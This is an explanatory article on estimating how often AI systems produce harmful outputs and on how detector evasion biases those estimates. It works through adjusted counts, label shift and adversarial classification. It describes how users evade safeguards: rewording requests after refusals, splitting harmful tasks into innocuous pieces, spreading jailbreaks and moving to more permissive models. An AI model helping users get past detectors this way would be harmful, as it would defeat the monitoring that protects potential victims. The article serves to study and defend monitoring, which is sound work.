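# How evasion of detectors biases estimates of how often AI systems produce harm

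## How does a count of flagged outputs become a prevalence estimate?

Companies that run large AI systems want to know how often those systems produce harmful outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon or help with a fraud. The prevalence, written π, is the share of all outputs in a period that are harmful. Nobody can read every output of a system that answers millions of requests, so companies use a detector, which is a classifier or a second language model that flags outputs as harmful. They count the flags, then correct the count for the errors they know the detector makes.

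The correction comes from epidemiology and machine learning. It works only if the detector is as likely to flag harmful outputs in deployment as those the developer used to measure the detector's errors. Evasion, which is any change, deliberate or learned from others, that makes the detector less likely to flag harmful outputs, breaks this condition. Where evasion is common, the detector misses more harmful outputs than the correction allows for, so the estimate is usually too low.

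### The flagged share

Two rates describe a detector's errors. The detection rate t is the share of harmful outputs the detector flags. Medical writers call this sensitivity, and machine-learning writers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The miss rate is 1 − t. The false-positive rate f is the share of harmless outputs the detector flags.

Suppose a system produces one million outputs, 1,000 of them harmful, so that π = 0.001. With t = 0.90, the detector flags 900 of the harmful outputs. With f = 0.0005, it also flags about 500 of the 999,000 harmless ones, for about 1,400 flags in all. Even with a detector this good, a developer who reported the flagged share, q, as the prevalence would publish 0.14% when the true figure is 0.10%.

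A method that estimates the prevalence of a class in unlabelled data is a quantifier, and reporting q as it stands is the simplest quantifier there is. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call it "classify and count" and note that it tends to inherit the bias of the classifier. How large the bias is, and even its sign, depends on the prevalence. With t and f held at the values above:

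| Harmful outputs per million | Flagged outputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 590 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 5,000 | 4,998 |
| 20,000 | 18,490 |

The raw count is almost six times too high in the first row and about 8% too low in the last. Near 5,000 harmful outputs, it is right because the false positives offset the misses. The raw count also understates growth. If harmful outputs double from 1,000 to 2,000, flags rise only from 1,400 to about 2,300, or 64%.

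*Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) describes a text classifier trained on 100 positive and 100 negative documents. It scored nearly 90% on F-measure, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), but it consistently miscounted positives once their share of the test set moved away from one half. Forman points out that tuning the flagging threshold until false positives and misses cancel doesn't solve this, because the right threshold depends on the prevalence being estimated.

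### The adjusted count

Every flag is either a harmful output that the detector caught or a harmless one that it flagged by mistake. Hence

q = πt + (1 − π)f.

Collecting the terms in π gives q = f + π(t − f), and solving for π gives

π = (q − f)/(t − f).

This is the adjusted count. In the running example, q is 0.0013995 before rounding. Subtracting f leaves 0.0008995, and dividing that by t − f = 0.8995 gives 0.001. The estimate is therefore 1,000 harmful outputs, which is correct. The same formula recovers the true figure in every row of the table.

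Forman derived the adjustment from the four cells of a confusion matrix, the table that crosses true classes with predicted ones, and gave it its name. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is and supplied the adjustment. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, traces it to at least the 1960s, before either paper.

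The correction works even with a poor detector, provided the value used for t is correct. If t were only 0.50, the detector would flag 500 harmful outputs and about 500 harmless ones, and the estimate would again be (0.0009995 − 0.0005)/0.4995 = 0.001. However, t must differ from f, because a detector that flags both classes equally often gives no information about π, and the denominator is zero.

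The formula can also give impossible values. With f = 0.0005, fewer than 500 flags per million outputs gives a negative prevalence. Forman limits the estimate to the possible range. Tasche treats such values as a sign that either the error rates are inaccurate or the assumption behind the formula fails.

When harm is rare, the false-positive rate f strongly affects the estimate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its false-positive rate at 0.031. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the false-positive rate was estimated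 from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

A developer can get a much smaller standard error, because harmless outputs are plentiful. Suppose the developer measures t on 1,000 labelled harmful outputs and f on 100,000 labelled harmless ones. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula, as Edwards and colleagues give it, then gives a standard error of about 90 on the estimate of 1,000, and f again contributes most of it. This standard error covers only sampling noise, because the formula assumes that t and f are the same in deployment as in the labelled data.

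### Label shift

The equation q = πt + (1 − π)f holds for any data, as long as t and f are the detector's true and false positive rates on those same data. To measure these rates on deployment outputs, a developer would have to know which outputs are harmful, and would then already know the prevalence. So t and f come from a labelled set, in which people have marked each output as harmful or harmless. The adjusted count therefore combines q, measured on deployment outputs, with t and f, measured on a different population.

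Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) point out in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* that, without a further assumption, the observed data provide no information about the prevalence in the unlabelled population. In the running example, about 1,400 flags are equally consistent with 1,000 harmful outputs at a detection rate of 0.90 and 2,000 at a detection rate of 0.45.

The usual assumption is label shift, also called prior probability shift. Write X for the features of an output (its words, its length, anything a detector could use) and Y for its label, 1 if harmful and 0 if harmless. The class-conditional distribution P(X | Y = 1) describes how features are distributed among harmful outputs, and P(X | Y = 0) does the same for harmless ones. Label shift is the assumption that, between the labelled set and deployment,

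P_labelled(X | Y = y) = P_deployment(X | Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1,

while P(Y), the prevalence, is free to change. González and colleagues illustrate it with handwriting. A classifier learns from the digits 0 to 9 and then meets only binary numbers. The mix of digits has changed completely, but each 0 and each 1 still looks like the 0s and 1s in the training data.

A detector is a fixed rule that flags an output whenever its features X fall in some region A. Its detection rate t is P(X in A | Y = 1), and its false-positive rate f is P(X in A | Y = 0). Because A is fixed, both rates depend only on the class-conditional distributions of X and not on the prevalence π. If those distributions are the same in the two populations, t and f are too.

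Unlike t and f, precision depends on how common harmful outputs are. In the running example, 64% of flags are correct, but if harmful outputs fell to 100 per million, only 15% would be, even with no change in the detector or in what harm looks like. The correction therefore uses t and f instead of precision.

Tasche proves that the adjusted count is Fisher consistent under label shift, which means roughly that it would equal the true prevalence if it were computed on the whole population instead of a sample. Vaz and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the distribution of the detector's output stays the same within each class. Harmful outputs could therefore move to new topics or languages without biasing the estimate, as long as the detector still flagged 90% of them.

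Forman tested the adjusted count by drawing documents from a benchmark and removing positives or negatives at random until the test set had the desired share of positives. Random removal leaves each class looking as it did before, so the procedure builds label shift into the test. According to González and colleagues, most later evaluations follow the same protocol. Good results from such experiments show that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how often it holds. Forman placed "class drift", in which the character of a class changes over time, outside the scope of the paper. González and colleagues simulated other kinds of change and found no quantifier robust to all of them. They describe a constant P(X | Y) as difficult to fulfil or verify in practice.

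### Methods that use the whole score

Most detectors produce a score before they produce a flag. The adjusted count ignores that score, but two other families of quantifier use it. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses expectation-maximisation. The method starts from the prevalence in the training data, reweights each output's estimated probability of harm by the ratio of the current prevalence to the training prevalence, takes the average of the new probabilities as the next prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stabilises. In a test on artificial data with a true prevalence of 10% and a training prevalence of 50%, it returned 14.7% on average, while the adjusted count returned 18.1%. The second family, distribution matching, builds histograms of the scores of labelled harmful and harmless outputs, then finds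 the mixture of the two that best fits the scores seen in deployment. Forman found a version of this surprisingly accurate with as few as ten positive training examples. Both families extract more information from the same data, but they rely on the same assumption. Saerens and colleagues state explicitly that the densities within each class do not change, and a histogram of old harmful outputs is useful only if new ones receive similar scores.

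### The rival assumption

One can instead assume covariate shift, where the features of outputs may change in frequency but P(Y | X), the probability that an output with given features is harmful, stays the same. The developer uses labelled data to learn what share of outputs at each score is harmful (the calibration curve), then assigns each deployment output the share for its score and averages these values to estimate prevalence.

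The choice of assumption changes the estimate. Suppose flags in the running example double, from about 1,400 to about 2,800. Under label shift, the adjusted count is roughly 2,560 harmful outputs. If we instead assume that a flag still has a 64% chance of being correct and an unflagged output still has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the estimate is 1,900. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which assuming fixed class-conditional distributions amplifies any change in the detector's output and assuming a fixed calibration curve dampens it.

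Wu and Resnick propose choosing an assumption by asking whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. A disease causes symptoms, and a buyer who already likes a product finds words to recommend it. Label shift is the natural assumption in such cases, since more sick people means more of the same symptoms. But when readers decide whether a review is helpful, they weigh features such as its length and politeness, so the features cause the label and P(Y | X) stays stable.

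They also simulated the effect of choosing the wrong assumption. In one simulation, the label produced the features, and prevalence rose from 20% in the labelled population to 60% in the new one. Distribution matching, which assumes label shift, gave an estimate of about 60% with either a strong or a weak classifier. The calibration curve gave 52.6% with the strong classifier and 23.9% with the weak one. In the opposite case, where the features produced the label, distribution matching with a weak classifier gave 98% when the true prevalence was 33.4%. A strong classifier reduces the error from a wrong assumption but does not eliminate it.

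The two assumptions also gave different estimates on real data. Wu and Resnick used a public toxicity classifier and about 1,150 labelled comments from each platform to estimate the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in 2022. Sampling error was small compared with the difference between the estimates under the two assumptions. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X was estimated to be less toxic than Reddit under fixed class-conditional distributions, but more toxic under a fixed calibration curve.

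Harmful AI outputs fit both causal stories. A user who intends to commit fraud causes outputs with a certain vocabulary, much as a disease causes symptoms. But the expert who labels an output applies a policy to its text, so the text determines the label. On that second reading, the rival assumption seems almost impossible to violate, because whether a given text is harmful under the policy doesn't depend on how common such texts are.

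The estimate uses only each text's score, not the full text, and Wu and Resnick show that a fixed P(Y | X) does not guarantee a fixed calibration curve. A harmless text and a harmful one can receive the same low score. If the harmful kind becomes more common, the old curve is wrong at that score, even though experts would not change any labels. In the running example, the calibration curve gives an unflagged output a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Evasion raises that chance, but the developer's estimate still uses the old value.

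## Why do harmful outputs in deployment stop resembling the labelled ones?

The deployment detection rate, t′, can differ from the rate t that the developer measured on the labelled set for five reasons. The labelled set may come from staged or synthetic cases, new kinds of misuse appear, methods of evasion spread from user to user, harmful projects extend over many outputs, and some users adapt to the detector's responses. Only the last of these requires anyone to react to the detector, so t can be wrong for deployment even when users don't know the detector exists.

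### How the harmful class departs from its labels

Harmful outputs are hard to collect. In the running example, an expert who labelled 10,000 randomly chosen outputs would find about ten harmful ones. Developers therefore fill their labelled sets with outputs that testers provoked on purpose (red-teaming) or that a language model was asked to write. This can make the estimate too high or too low. Testers who try harder than ordinary users produce outputs that are harder to flag, which makes t too low and the estimate too high. Synthetic cases whose purpose is more obvious than that of real ones make t too high and the estimate too low. The error is worst when the set is gathered from the detector's own past flags, because the detector flags every one of them again and t comes out at 1.

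In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. They write that testing on AI companies' own traffic would be the most accurate method but that privacy restrictions rule it out. Instead, they took jailbreaks from archived pages of a website where users voted on them, sampling in proportion to the votes, and added relabelled examples from a second collection and ordinary chats from a third. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. It uses votes on one website to approximate frequency of use, and it leaves out attacks that take several turns and jailbreaks that serve only one purpose. A detection rate measured on it therefore applies to popular, reusable, single-turn jailbreaks. Whether it applies to a company's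 traffic depends on how much of the harm there comes from jailbreaks of that kind.

Even a labelled set that matched deployment when the developer built it goes out of date as new kinds of misuse appear. The deployment detection rate is an average over all the kinds of harm in the class, weighted by how common each one is. That average includes new kinds of harm, whose detection rates nobody has measured. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One category of misuse the company had identified since November 2025 was software for conventional weapons, with six cases. Anthropic has since launched classifiers aimed at high-yield explosives and weapons development. Until a developer has labelled examples of a new category, the developer's value of t contains no information about that category.

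It can also be unclear which outputs count as harmful. In cases Anthropic describes, two researchers used Claude for work on toxins, and Anthropic's biological classifier largely didn't impede them. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from getting information about known weapons. It does not assert that the researchers meant harm. If the policy classes such outputs as harmless, they don't affect the estimate. If the developer widens the policy to include them, it needs a new t, because the old one describes a narrower class.

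When a method of evasion spreads, it changes many outputs at once. Piet and colleagues describe how someone discovers a jailbreak, others share and promote it, and users then adopt it at scale. They assume that these users are unaware of the detector or do not try to evade it. The users want the model to comply, and any effect on the detector is a by-product. Even so, a new form of harmful output may quickly grow from a handful of cases to a sizeable share of all harmful outputs. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on the first month of their data missed a growing share of jailbreaks over the following nine months. Spread can also help the developer, because a form that thousands of people copy is easy to recognise once someone has labelled it.

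Harm spread over several outputs raises a different problem, because each output may be harmless on its own. One of Anthropic's cases is a Russian procurement operation whose quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane. Another is a network of dating apps that passed off Claude's messages as those of real people. It sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and no single exchange revealed the deception. An expert who read those messages one at a time could reasonably label all of them harmless. The prevalence of harmful outputs would then be zero for this operation, and a perfect detector would flag none of them. If the expert read the whole account instead, the same messages could all count as harmful.

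Dividing a task can therefore lower t′, if each part keeps some trace of harm that an expert would notice but the detector misses. It can also remove the harm from the quantity being estimated. Better values of t and f help only in the first case. Anthropic reports that in one surveillance case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently on work that the user had broken into smaller pieces. This finding concerns one actor and covers refusals as well as detection, so it doesn't provide a general rate.

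### Adaptation as a repeated game

A user who sees a request refused, an output withheld or an account closed learns something about the safeguards. After a refusal, several operators in Anthropic's cases tried again with milder wording for the same purpose. The harmful outputs they obtain this way stay in Anthropic's traffic but have different features. One platform that served life scientists regained access within days of a ban, and its developer changed it to send biology requests to other, more permissive models. When a user switches to another company's model like this, any harmful output appears in that company's traffic instead of Anthropic's.

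Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, distinguish such responses from ordinary drift. Topics and vocabulary change whether or not a detector exists, but here the change is a function of the classifier itself. Their model, which they tested on spam, has two players. Classifier sorts items into malicious and innocent. Adversary can turn a malicious item x into x′ at a cost W(x, x′), and cannot alter innocent ones. Write G for what Adversary gains when a malicious item passes as innocent. Adversary finds the cheapest change that would get the item past Classifier, and makes it only if Classifier would otherwise flag the item and

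W(x, x′) < G.

A spammer, in their example, will not alter an email to the point where it no longer helps sell the product.

This rule predicts which harmful outputs will change. Suppose a user is willing to work up to ten hours to get an unflagged output. Altering an output that scores just above the flagging threshold might take one hour, and altering one that scores far above it might take thirty, so the user alters only the first. Harmful outputs therefore become rarer just above the threshold and more common below it. Harmless outputs don't change, so f is still correct, but t no longer is.

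*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a wider setting, in which the people who respond to a classifier need not be malicious. In its model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and another called Contestant then decides whether to change an input to suit it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so changing a rejected input to get it accepted is worthwhile if the change costs less than 2. For example, a school might admit pupils by the number of books at home because that number predicts success, but parents who know the rule can buy books just to meet it. Jury can allow for this by choosing a classifier that remains accurate after Contestant has responded. For a broad family of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues give algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, but for general cost functions, finding even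 an approximately optimal classifier is computationally intractable. They argue that keeping the classifier secret is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions.

For prevalence estimation, it matters when the developer measures accuracy. Jury's score depends on inputs as they look after users have responded to the detector. If the developer measures t on outputs that users produced before they encountered the detector, t will be wrong, even for a detector designed with strategic users in mind.

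Both models treat the true label as fixed. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption, because actions that change a prediction can also change the outcome. A user who fails to get a fraudulent letter may ask for an honest one instead, in which case prevalence falls and t need not change. If the user disguises the fraudulent request, the features change but the label doesn't. As the paper points out, such gaming changes P(Y | X) as well as P(X). It also changes P(X | Y = 1), so neither label shift nor the rival assumption of covariate shift holds. Both responses reduce the number of flags, so a developer who sees only flags can't tell whether users have stopped making fraudulent requests or started disguising them.

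In practice the game has many rounds. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, describes the adversary changing strategy to avoid the current classifier and the other side then updating the classifier in response. The consequence for t is easier to see with notation from work on performative prediction, where making a prediction changes what is predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution of data a developer sees after deploying a model with parameters θ.

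Suppose the developer labels outputs from January, when detector θ₁ was running, then uses some of them to train a better detector, θ₂, and the rest to measure θ₂'s detection rate, t. All of these outputs come from D(θ₁). In February, the developer deploys θ₂ and users respond to it, so the flags now come from D(θ₂). The measured t is still θ₂'s detection rate on outputs from users who were responding to θ₁. Holding out a separate test set usually protects against an over-optimistic result, but it doesn't help here because the test set is also from January.

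The rounds need not go on for ever. *Performative Prediction* (2020) describes how retraining can settle at a stable point, where retraining on the data that a model induces returns the same model. If users' behaviour settles too, the adjusted count can account for evasion, however many users evade, provided the labels come from deployment, because last month's labelled outputs then give the right t for this month.

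It is unknown whether the behaviour of AI systems' users ever stabilises. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets a population's response depend on its current state as well as on the model, so it covers groups that acquire information and resources at different rates. The paper gives conditions under which retraining still converges. Until it does, t′ can keep falling after an update even if the developer changes nothing further, because slower groups are still learning what faster ones already know. Dalvi and colleagues are doubtful about equilibrium because it assumes that opponents play optimally, which they call highly unrealistic. Their own analysis mostly stops after one move by each side.

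### What a filter leaves to count

Developers often use a detector as a filter, blocking what it flags and delivering the rest. In the running example, the filter stops 900 harmful outputs and about 500 harmless ones. Users receive roughly 998,600 outputs, including the 100 harmful ones the detector missed.

Now suppose the developer wants the prevalence of harm among delivered outputs and runs the same detector over them. It flags nothing, so q = 0. With t and f from the labelled set, the adjusted count is

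(0 − 0.0005)/(0.90 − 0.0005) ≈ −0.00056,

or about minus 556 harmful outputs per million. A developer who limits the estimate to the possible range, as Forman does, reports zero. The formula fails because the detection rate on delivered outputs is zero, whatever it was on the labelled set. No user has to evade anything for this to happen, since the filter itself has removed every harmful output that the detector can recognise.

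The developer can instead count flags before the filter acts, estimate that the system generated 1,000 harmful outputs, and multiply by the miss rate of 0.10 to get 100 delivered. This is correct under label shift. But the calculation now uses t twice, once to estimate how much harm the system generated and once to estimate how much got through. If the same 1,400 flags come instead from 2,000 harmful outputs at a detection rate of 0.45, both estimates are wrong:

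| Per million outputs generated | t′ = 0.90 | t′ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs generated | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful outputs blocked | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful outputs delivered | 100 | 1,100 |
| Developer's estimate of harm generated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Developer's estimate of harm delivered | 100 | 100 |

Evasion distorts estimates of harm delivered, meaning harm that reaches victims, more than estimates of harm generated. In the right-hand column, the estimate of harm delivered is one eleventh of the true figure, while the estimate of harm generated is half the true figure.

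A second detector, run on the delivered outputs, can find some of the harmful ones that the filter missed. But its detection rate has to be measured on labelled harmful outputs that the filter also missed. Of 1,000 labelled harmful outputs, the filter missed only 100. If the two detectors were trained on similar data, the second will catch a smaller share of those 100 than of the full set.

Filtering also gives users more to adapt to, because a blocked output immediately shows them the detector's decision. They get no such feedback when the detector silently records its flags. A developer who measures t′ accurately during a silent trial may therefore find that it falls after they switch on blocking.

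### Do the most dangerous users evade most?

Dalvi and colleagues' condition, W < G, gives a reason to think so. Someone who wants help with a weapon or a large fraud gains more from an unflagged output than someone who wants an offensive joke, and will accept a higher cost to get it. Skill lowers that cost, and patience allows more attempts. In one of Anthropic's cases, a cell in Yemen that was developing guided weapons hid the purpose of its software and kept working even though safeguards blocked many of its requests. Anthropic treats overt malice as a frequent sign that an actor is not very sophisticated. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, similarly said that people do not openly declare that they want to build a biological weapon, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

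Some dangerous work may also look innocent even when nobody tries to disguise it. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Scientists in a similar programme today could ask an AI system ordinary technical questions in good faith. A detector might miss a large share of the resulting outputs, even though the scientists asking the questions weren't trying to evade it.

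However, evasion may also become harder as the severity of the harm increases. Developers put their strongest safeguards around the most serious harms, and a detailed technical answer may stop being useful if the user has to obscure too much of it. For example, one researcher planning work on a dangerous form of avian influenza used only Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, and judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

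People engaged in serious misuse can also be careless about hiding it. Users working for Iranian state propaganda institutions concealed where they were connecting from but repeatedly told Claude their locations, employers and roles. A Russian procurement manager had Claude write briefings that openly described the plan as a way to get around European trade controls. If people with state backing make such mistakes, more severe misuse is not always better hidden.

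These examples are weak evidence about how often they do, because careless actors are easier to catch. If there are 100 serious operations, half careless and half careful, and a company finds 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones, it will know of 40 careless operations and five careful ones. Almost nine in ten of the operations it knows about will be careless. Anthropic's selection of cases may bias the examples in the opposite direction, since it says it published the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

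Some cases came to light without a detector. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the company's intelligence programme as a safety net that finds harms its standard detection missed. These cases show that serious misuse can get past routine detection, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar operations went unreported.

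The claim that evasion rises with severity is therefore plausible but unproven, and it may hold for some kinds of harm and not others. That possibility makes it unsafe to apply a single detection rate to the most severe harms. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 harmful outputs in the running example concern weapons, and that the detector flags five of those and 895 of the other 990. The overall detection rate is still 0.90, and the adjusted count of all harmful outputs is still correct. But a developer who divided the five flagged weapons outputs by 0.90 would report about six instead of ten.

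## How large is the error, and in which direction does it run?

The adjusted count uses the detection rate t from the labelled set, but the flags come from outputs that the detector catches at the rate t′. The gap between these rates determines the error. Suppose that only the harmful outputs have changed, so the false-positive rate is still f. The flagged share in deployment is then

q = πt′ + (1 − π)f.

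The developer subtracts f, which leaves π(t′ − f), and divides by t − f. As traffic grows, the estimate converges to

π(t′ − f)/(t − f).

The estimate is the true prevalence multiplied by (t′ − f)/(t − f). When t′ equals t, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is correct. When evasion pushes t′ below t, the estimate is too low, and by the same percentage whether harm is common or rare.

### From the evading share to the undercount

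Write e for the evading share, which is the share of harmful outputs that come from evasion, and r for the fraction of these that the detector still flags. Then t′ = (1 − e)t + er. Substituting this into the result above gives an undercount (the amount by which the estimate falls short of the true prevalence) of

π × e(t − r)/(t − f).

In the running example, suppose 300 of the 1,000 harmful outputs are evasive and the detector flags 30 of them, so e = 0.3 and r = 0.1. The detector still flags 630 of the other 700, which makes the deployment detection rate 0.66. The estimate is then 0.001 × 0.6595/0.8995, or 733 harmful outputs per million, which is 267 too low.

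The formula also shows that the error is limited. If the detector flags evading outputs only as often as harmless ones (r = f), the estimate falls by exactly the evading share, e. It can fall only slightly further, because f is already close to zero. For the estimate to be one tenth of the true figure, about nine in ten harmful outputs would have to evade the detector. This is reassuring only to a developer who has independent reason to think e is small, since e can't be determined from the flags alone.

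More traffic doesn't help. If the developer knew t and f exactly, the approximate 95% confidence intervals would be:

| Outputs screened | Interval, in harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 to 1,475 |
| 1 million | 659 to 807 |
| 100 million | 726 to 741 |

Only the smallest sample gives an interval that contains the true figure of 1,000, and only because that interval is very wide. Allowing for error in t and f widens the intervals, but not by enough. If the developer measured those rates on 1,000 labelled harmful outputs and 100,000 harmless ones, the interval for a million screened outputs still runs only from about 560 to 905. Labelling more outputs of the old kind would narrow the interval around 733 again.

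### The gravest harms

The undercount can be much larger for a particular kind of harmful output than the 27% across all of them. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 harmful outputs are the most serious, and that 45 of those evade the detector. On average, the detector flags 4.5 of the five that don't evade and 4.5 of the 45 that do, or nine of the 50, a detection rate of 0.18. A developer who finds these nine among the flagged outputs and divides by 0.90 reports ten, a fifth of the true number.

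For the other 950 harmful outputs, the estimate is about 723, which is 24% too low. The developer therefore also underestimates the gravest outputs' share of all harmful outputs, putting it at 1.4% when it is 5%. If each of the gravest outputs did 100 times as much damage as any other harmful output, the developer would underestimate total damage by 71%.

These figures assume that nine in ten of the most serious harmful outputs evade detection. If those outputs evaded detection only as often as harmful outputs in general, the developer would report about 37 of the 50. The cases in the previous section give reasons to expect more evasion among serious misusers, but no one has measured how much more.

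### A trend with the wrong sign

If evasion is stable, a biased measure can still show whether harm is rising, which arguably matters more than the level of harm. When t′ is 0.66 in two periods, the estimate is 73% of the true figure in both, so a doubling of harm from 1,000 to 2,000 appears as a doubling from 733 to 1,466.

But evasion can grow along with harm. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful outputs per million in the first quarter, and none evade the detector. In the second quarter there are 1,300, of which 600 are evasive. The detector flags 60 of those 600 and 630 of the other 700, so t′ is about 0.53 and the estimate is 766. The estimate has fallen by 23% even though harm has risen by 30%.

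Less evasion than this would reverse the trend. If only the 300 additional outputs evaded detection, the estimate would rise by just 3%, to 1,033. If more than about 337 of the 1,300 outputs did, the estimate would fall. A few dozen existing users switching to the newcomers' methods would be enough to cause that fall, if each accounts for one output.

If a developer tightens its safeguards and users respond by evading detectors more often, the estimated rate of harm falls just when the developer expects harm to fall, so the drop can look convincing.

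A measured rate can also fall because the detector changes. In May 2022, the toxicity classifier behind Wu and Resnick's weekly estimates began to give many comments much lower scores. Their estimates based on fixed class-conditional distributions fell sharply on all three platforms at once. They considered a sudden and lasting change in actual toxicity unlikely. Estimates based on a calibration curve fitted separately to each version of the classifier moved only slightly. The researchers could correct for the change by rescoring their old labelled comments with the new version. Rescoring doesn't work against evasion, because the old labelled outputs include too few of the new kind that evade the detector.

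### When the estimate is too high

So far the false-positive rate has stayed the same. If it changes to f′ in deployment, the error in the estimate becomes

[π(t′ − t) + (1 − π)(f′ − f)]/(t − f).

Evasion makes t′ − t negative, which lowers the estimate. A change in harmless traffic can make f′ − f positive or negative. The second difference has far more weight in the estimate because there are 999 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

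Suppose that 300 harmful outputs evade the detector as before, and that a hospital starts to use the system. Its staff ask harmless questions about poisons and overdoses, which the detector often flags, so f doubles from 0.0005 to 0.001. The detector now raises 660 correct flags and 999 false ones. The adjustment still subtracts only about 500 false flags, which gives an estimate of about 1,289 harmful outputs. The developer would conclude that harm had risen by 29%, even though prevalence hasn't changed and the detector misses more than a third of harmful outputs.

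Much smaller changes in the false-flag rate f matter too. If f rose from 0.0005 to 0.00074, the extra false flags would offset the harmful cases the detector missed, and the estimate would be right by accident. If f halved, the estimate would fall to 456. Evasion always lowers the estimate, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the final figure is too high or too low.

An expert who reads all 1,659 flags will find that 660 are correct, and dividing 660 by 0.90 gives an estimate of 733. Reading the flags removes the error from harmless traffic but not the error from evasion, because the missed outputs aren't among the flags. A developer who checks flags carefully is therefore more likely to undercount harmful outputs than one who doesn't.

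Assuming a fixed calibration curve instead of label shift also leaves an error. The table shows both methods applied to the same cases. The curve comes from the original labelled data, in which 64% of flagged outputs and one in 10,000 unflagged outputs are harmful.

| Case, per million outputs | True number | Flags | Adjusted count | Fixed calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
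| 300 evade | 1,000 | 1,160 | 733 | 846 |
| 600 of 1,300 evade | 1,300 | 1,189 | 766 | 865 |
| 300 evade and f doubles | 1,000 | 1,659 | 1,289 | 1,167 |
| Harm doubles without evasion | 2,000 | 2,299 | 2,000 | 1,578 |

The calibration curve dampens any change in the flags, so it comes closer to the true figure in the three cases with evasion but misses much of a real increase. It also shows harm falling when 600 of 1,300 outputs evade detection.

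### What happens when only the positive class changes

Experiments on real and simulated data produce the same kinds of error, but none involves an adversary. The researchers changed the data themselves, or compared populations that happened to differ, so the results show how estimates respond to a change in a class but not how large a change real evaders would cause.

The experiment closest to the derivation above is by González and colleagues, who changed only the positive class. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, counting four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative. The training set held 5,000 reviews, half of them positive. Two thirds of the positive reviews were about books, and two thirds of the negative reviews about electronics.

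The researchers varied the share of positives in the test samples from 25% to 75% by adding or removing only positive book reviews. These reviews made up none of the positives at the lower end and almost nine in ten at the upper end, while the makeup of the negative class stayed the same. For comparison, the researchers also produced the same shares by label shift, which left the makeup of both classes unchanged.

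They trained logistic regression on the words in the reviews and compared six quantifiers: the plain count, the adjusted count, a version of each that uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, a form of distribution matching, and the expectation-maximisation method of Saerens and colleagues. They repeated the experiment with ten training sets and drew 50 test samples for each share of positives.

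The four methods that correct for a change in prevalence worked reasonably well under label shift but became less accurate when the make-up of the positive class changed. In that case, the two uncorrected methods became more accurate at the extremes.

González and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's training data, which contained twice as many positive reviews of books as of electronics. As a result, the classifier recognised positive book reviews more easily. The plain count tends to be too high when positives are rare, but in this experiment the rare positives were mostly about electronics. The classifier missed more of them, which lowered the count towards the true number. When positives are common, the plain count tends to be too low, but here most of them were about books, so the classifier caught more and the count rose towards the true number.

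Invented detection rates make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of positive book reviews and 50% of positive electronics reviews, for an average of 80% in training, and wrongly accepts 20% of negative reviews:

| True share of positives | Plain count, class unchanged | Plain count, class changed | Adjusted count, class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
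| 75% | 65% | 72.5% | 87.5% |

The adjusted count would have been exactly right in both rows if the class had stayed the same. Once the class changes, the adjusted count's error is five times that of the plain count. The adjustment removes a bias that the change in the class was already offsetting, which leaves the error from using the wrong detection rate.

The running example behaves in the same way. With 300 harmful outputs evading the detector, the developer's raw count is 1,160 flags, closer to the true 1,000 than the adjusted count of 733. Correction is still justified, because the raw count is closer here only because about 500 false flags happen to more than offset 340 missed outputs. With 20,000 harmful outputs per million and the same rate of evasion, the raw count would be about 13,690 and the adjusted count about 14,660, so the correction would bring the estimate closer to the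 true number.

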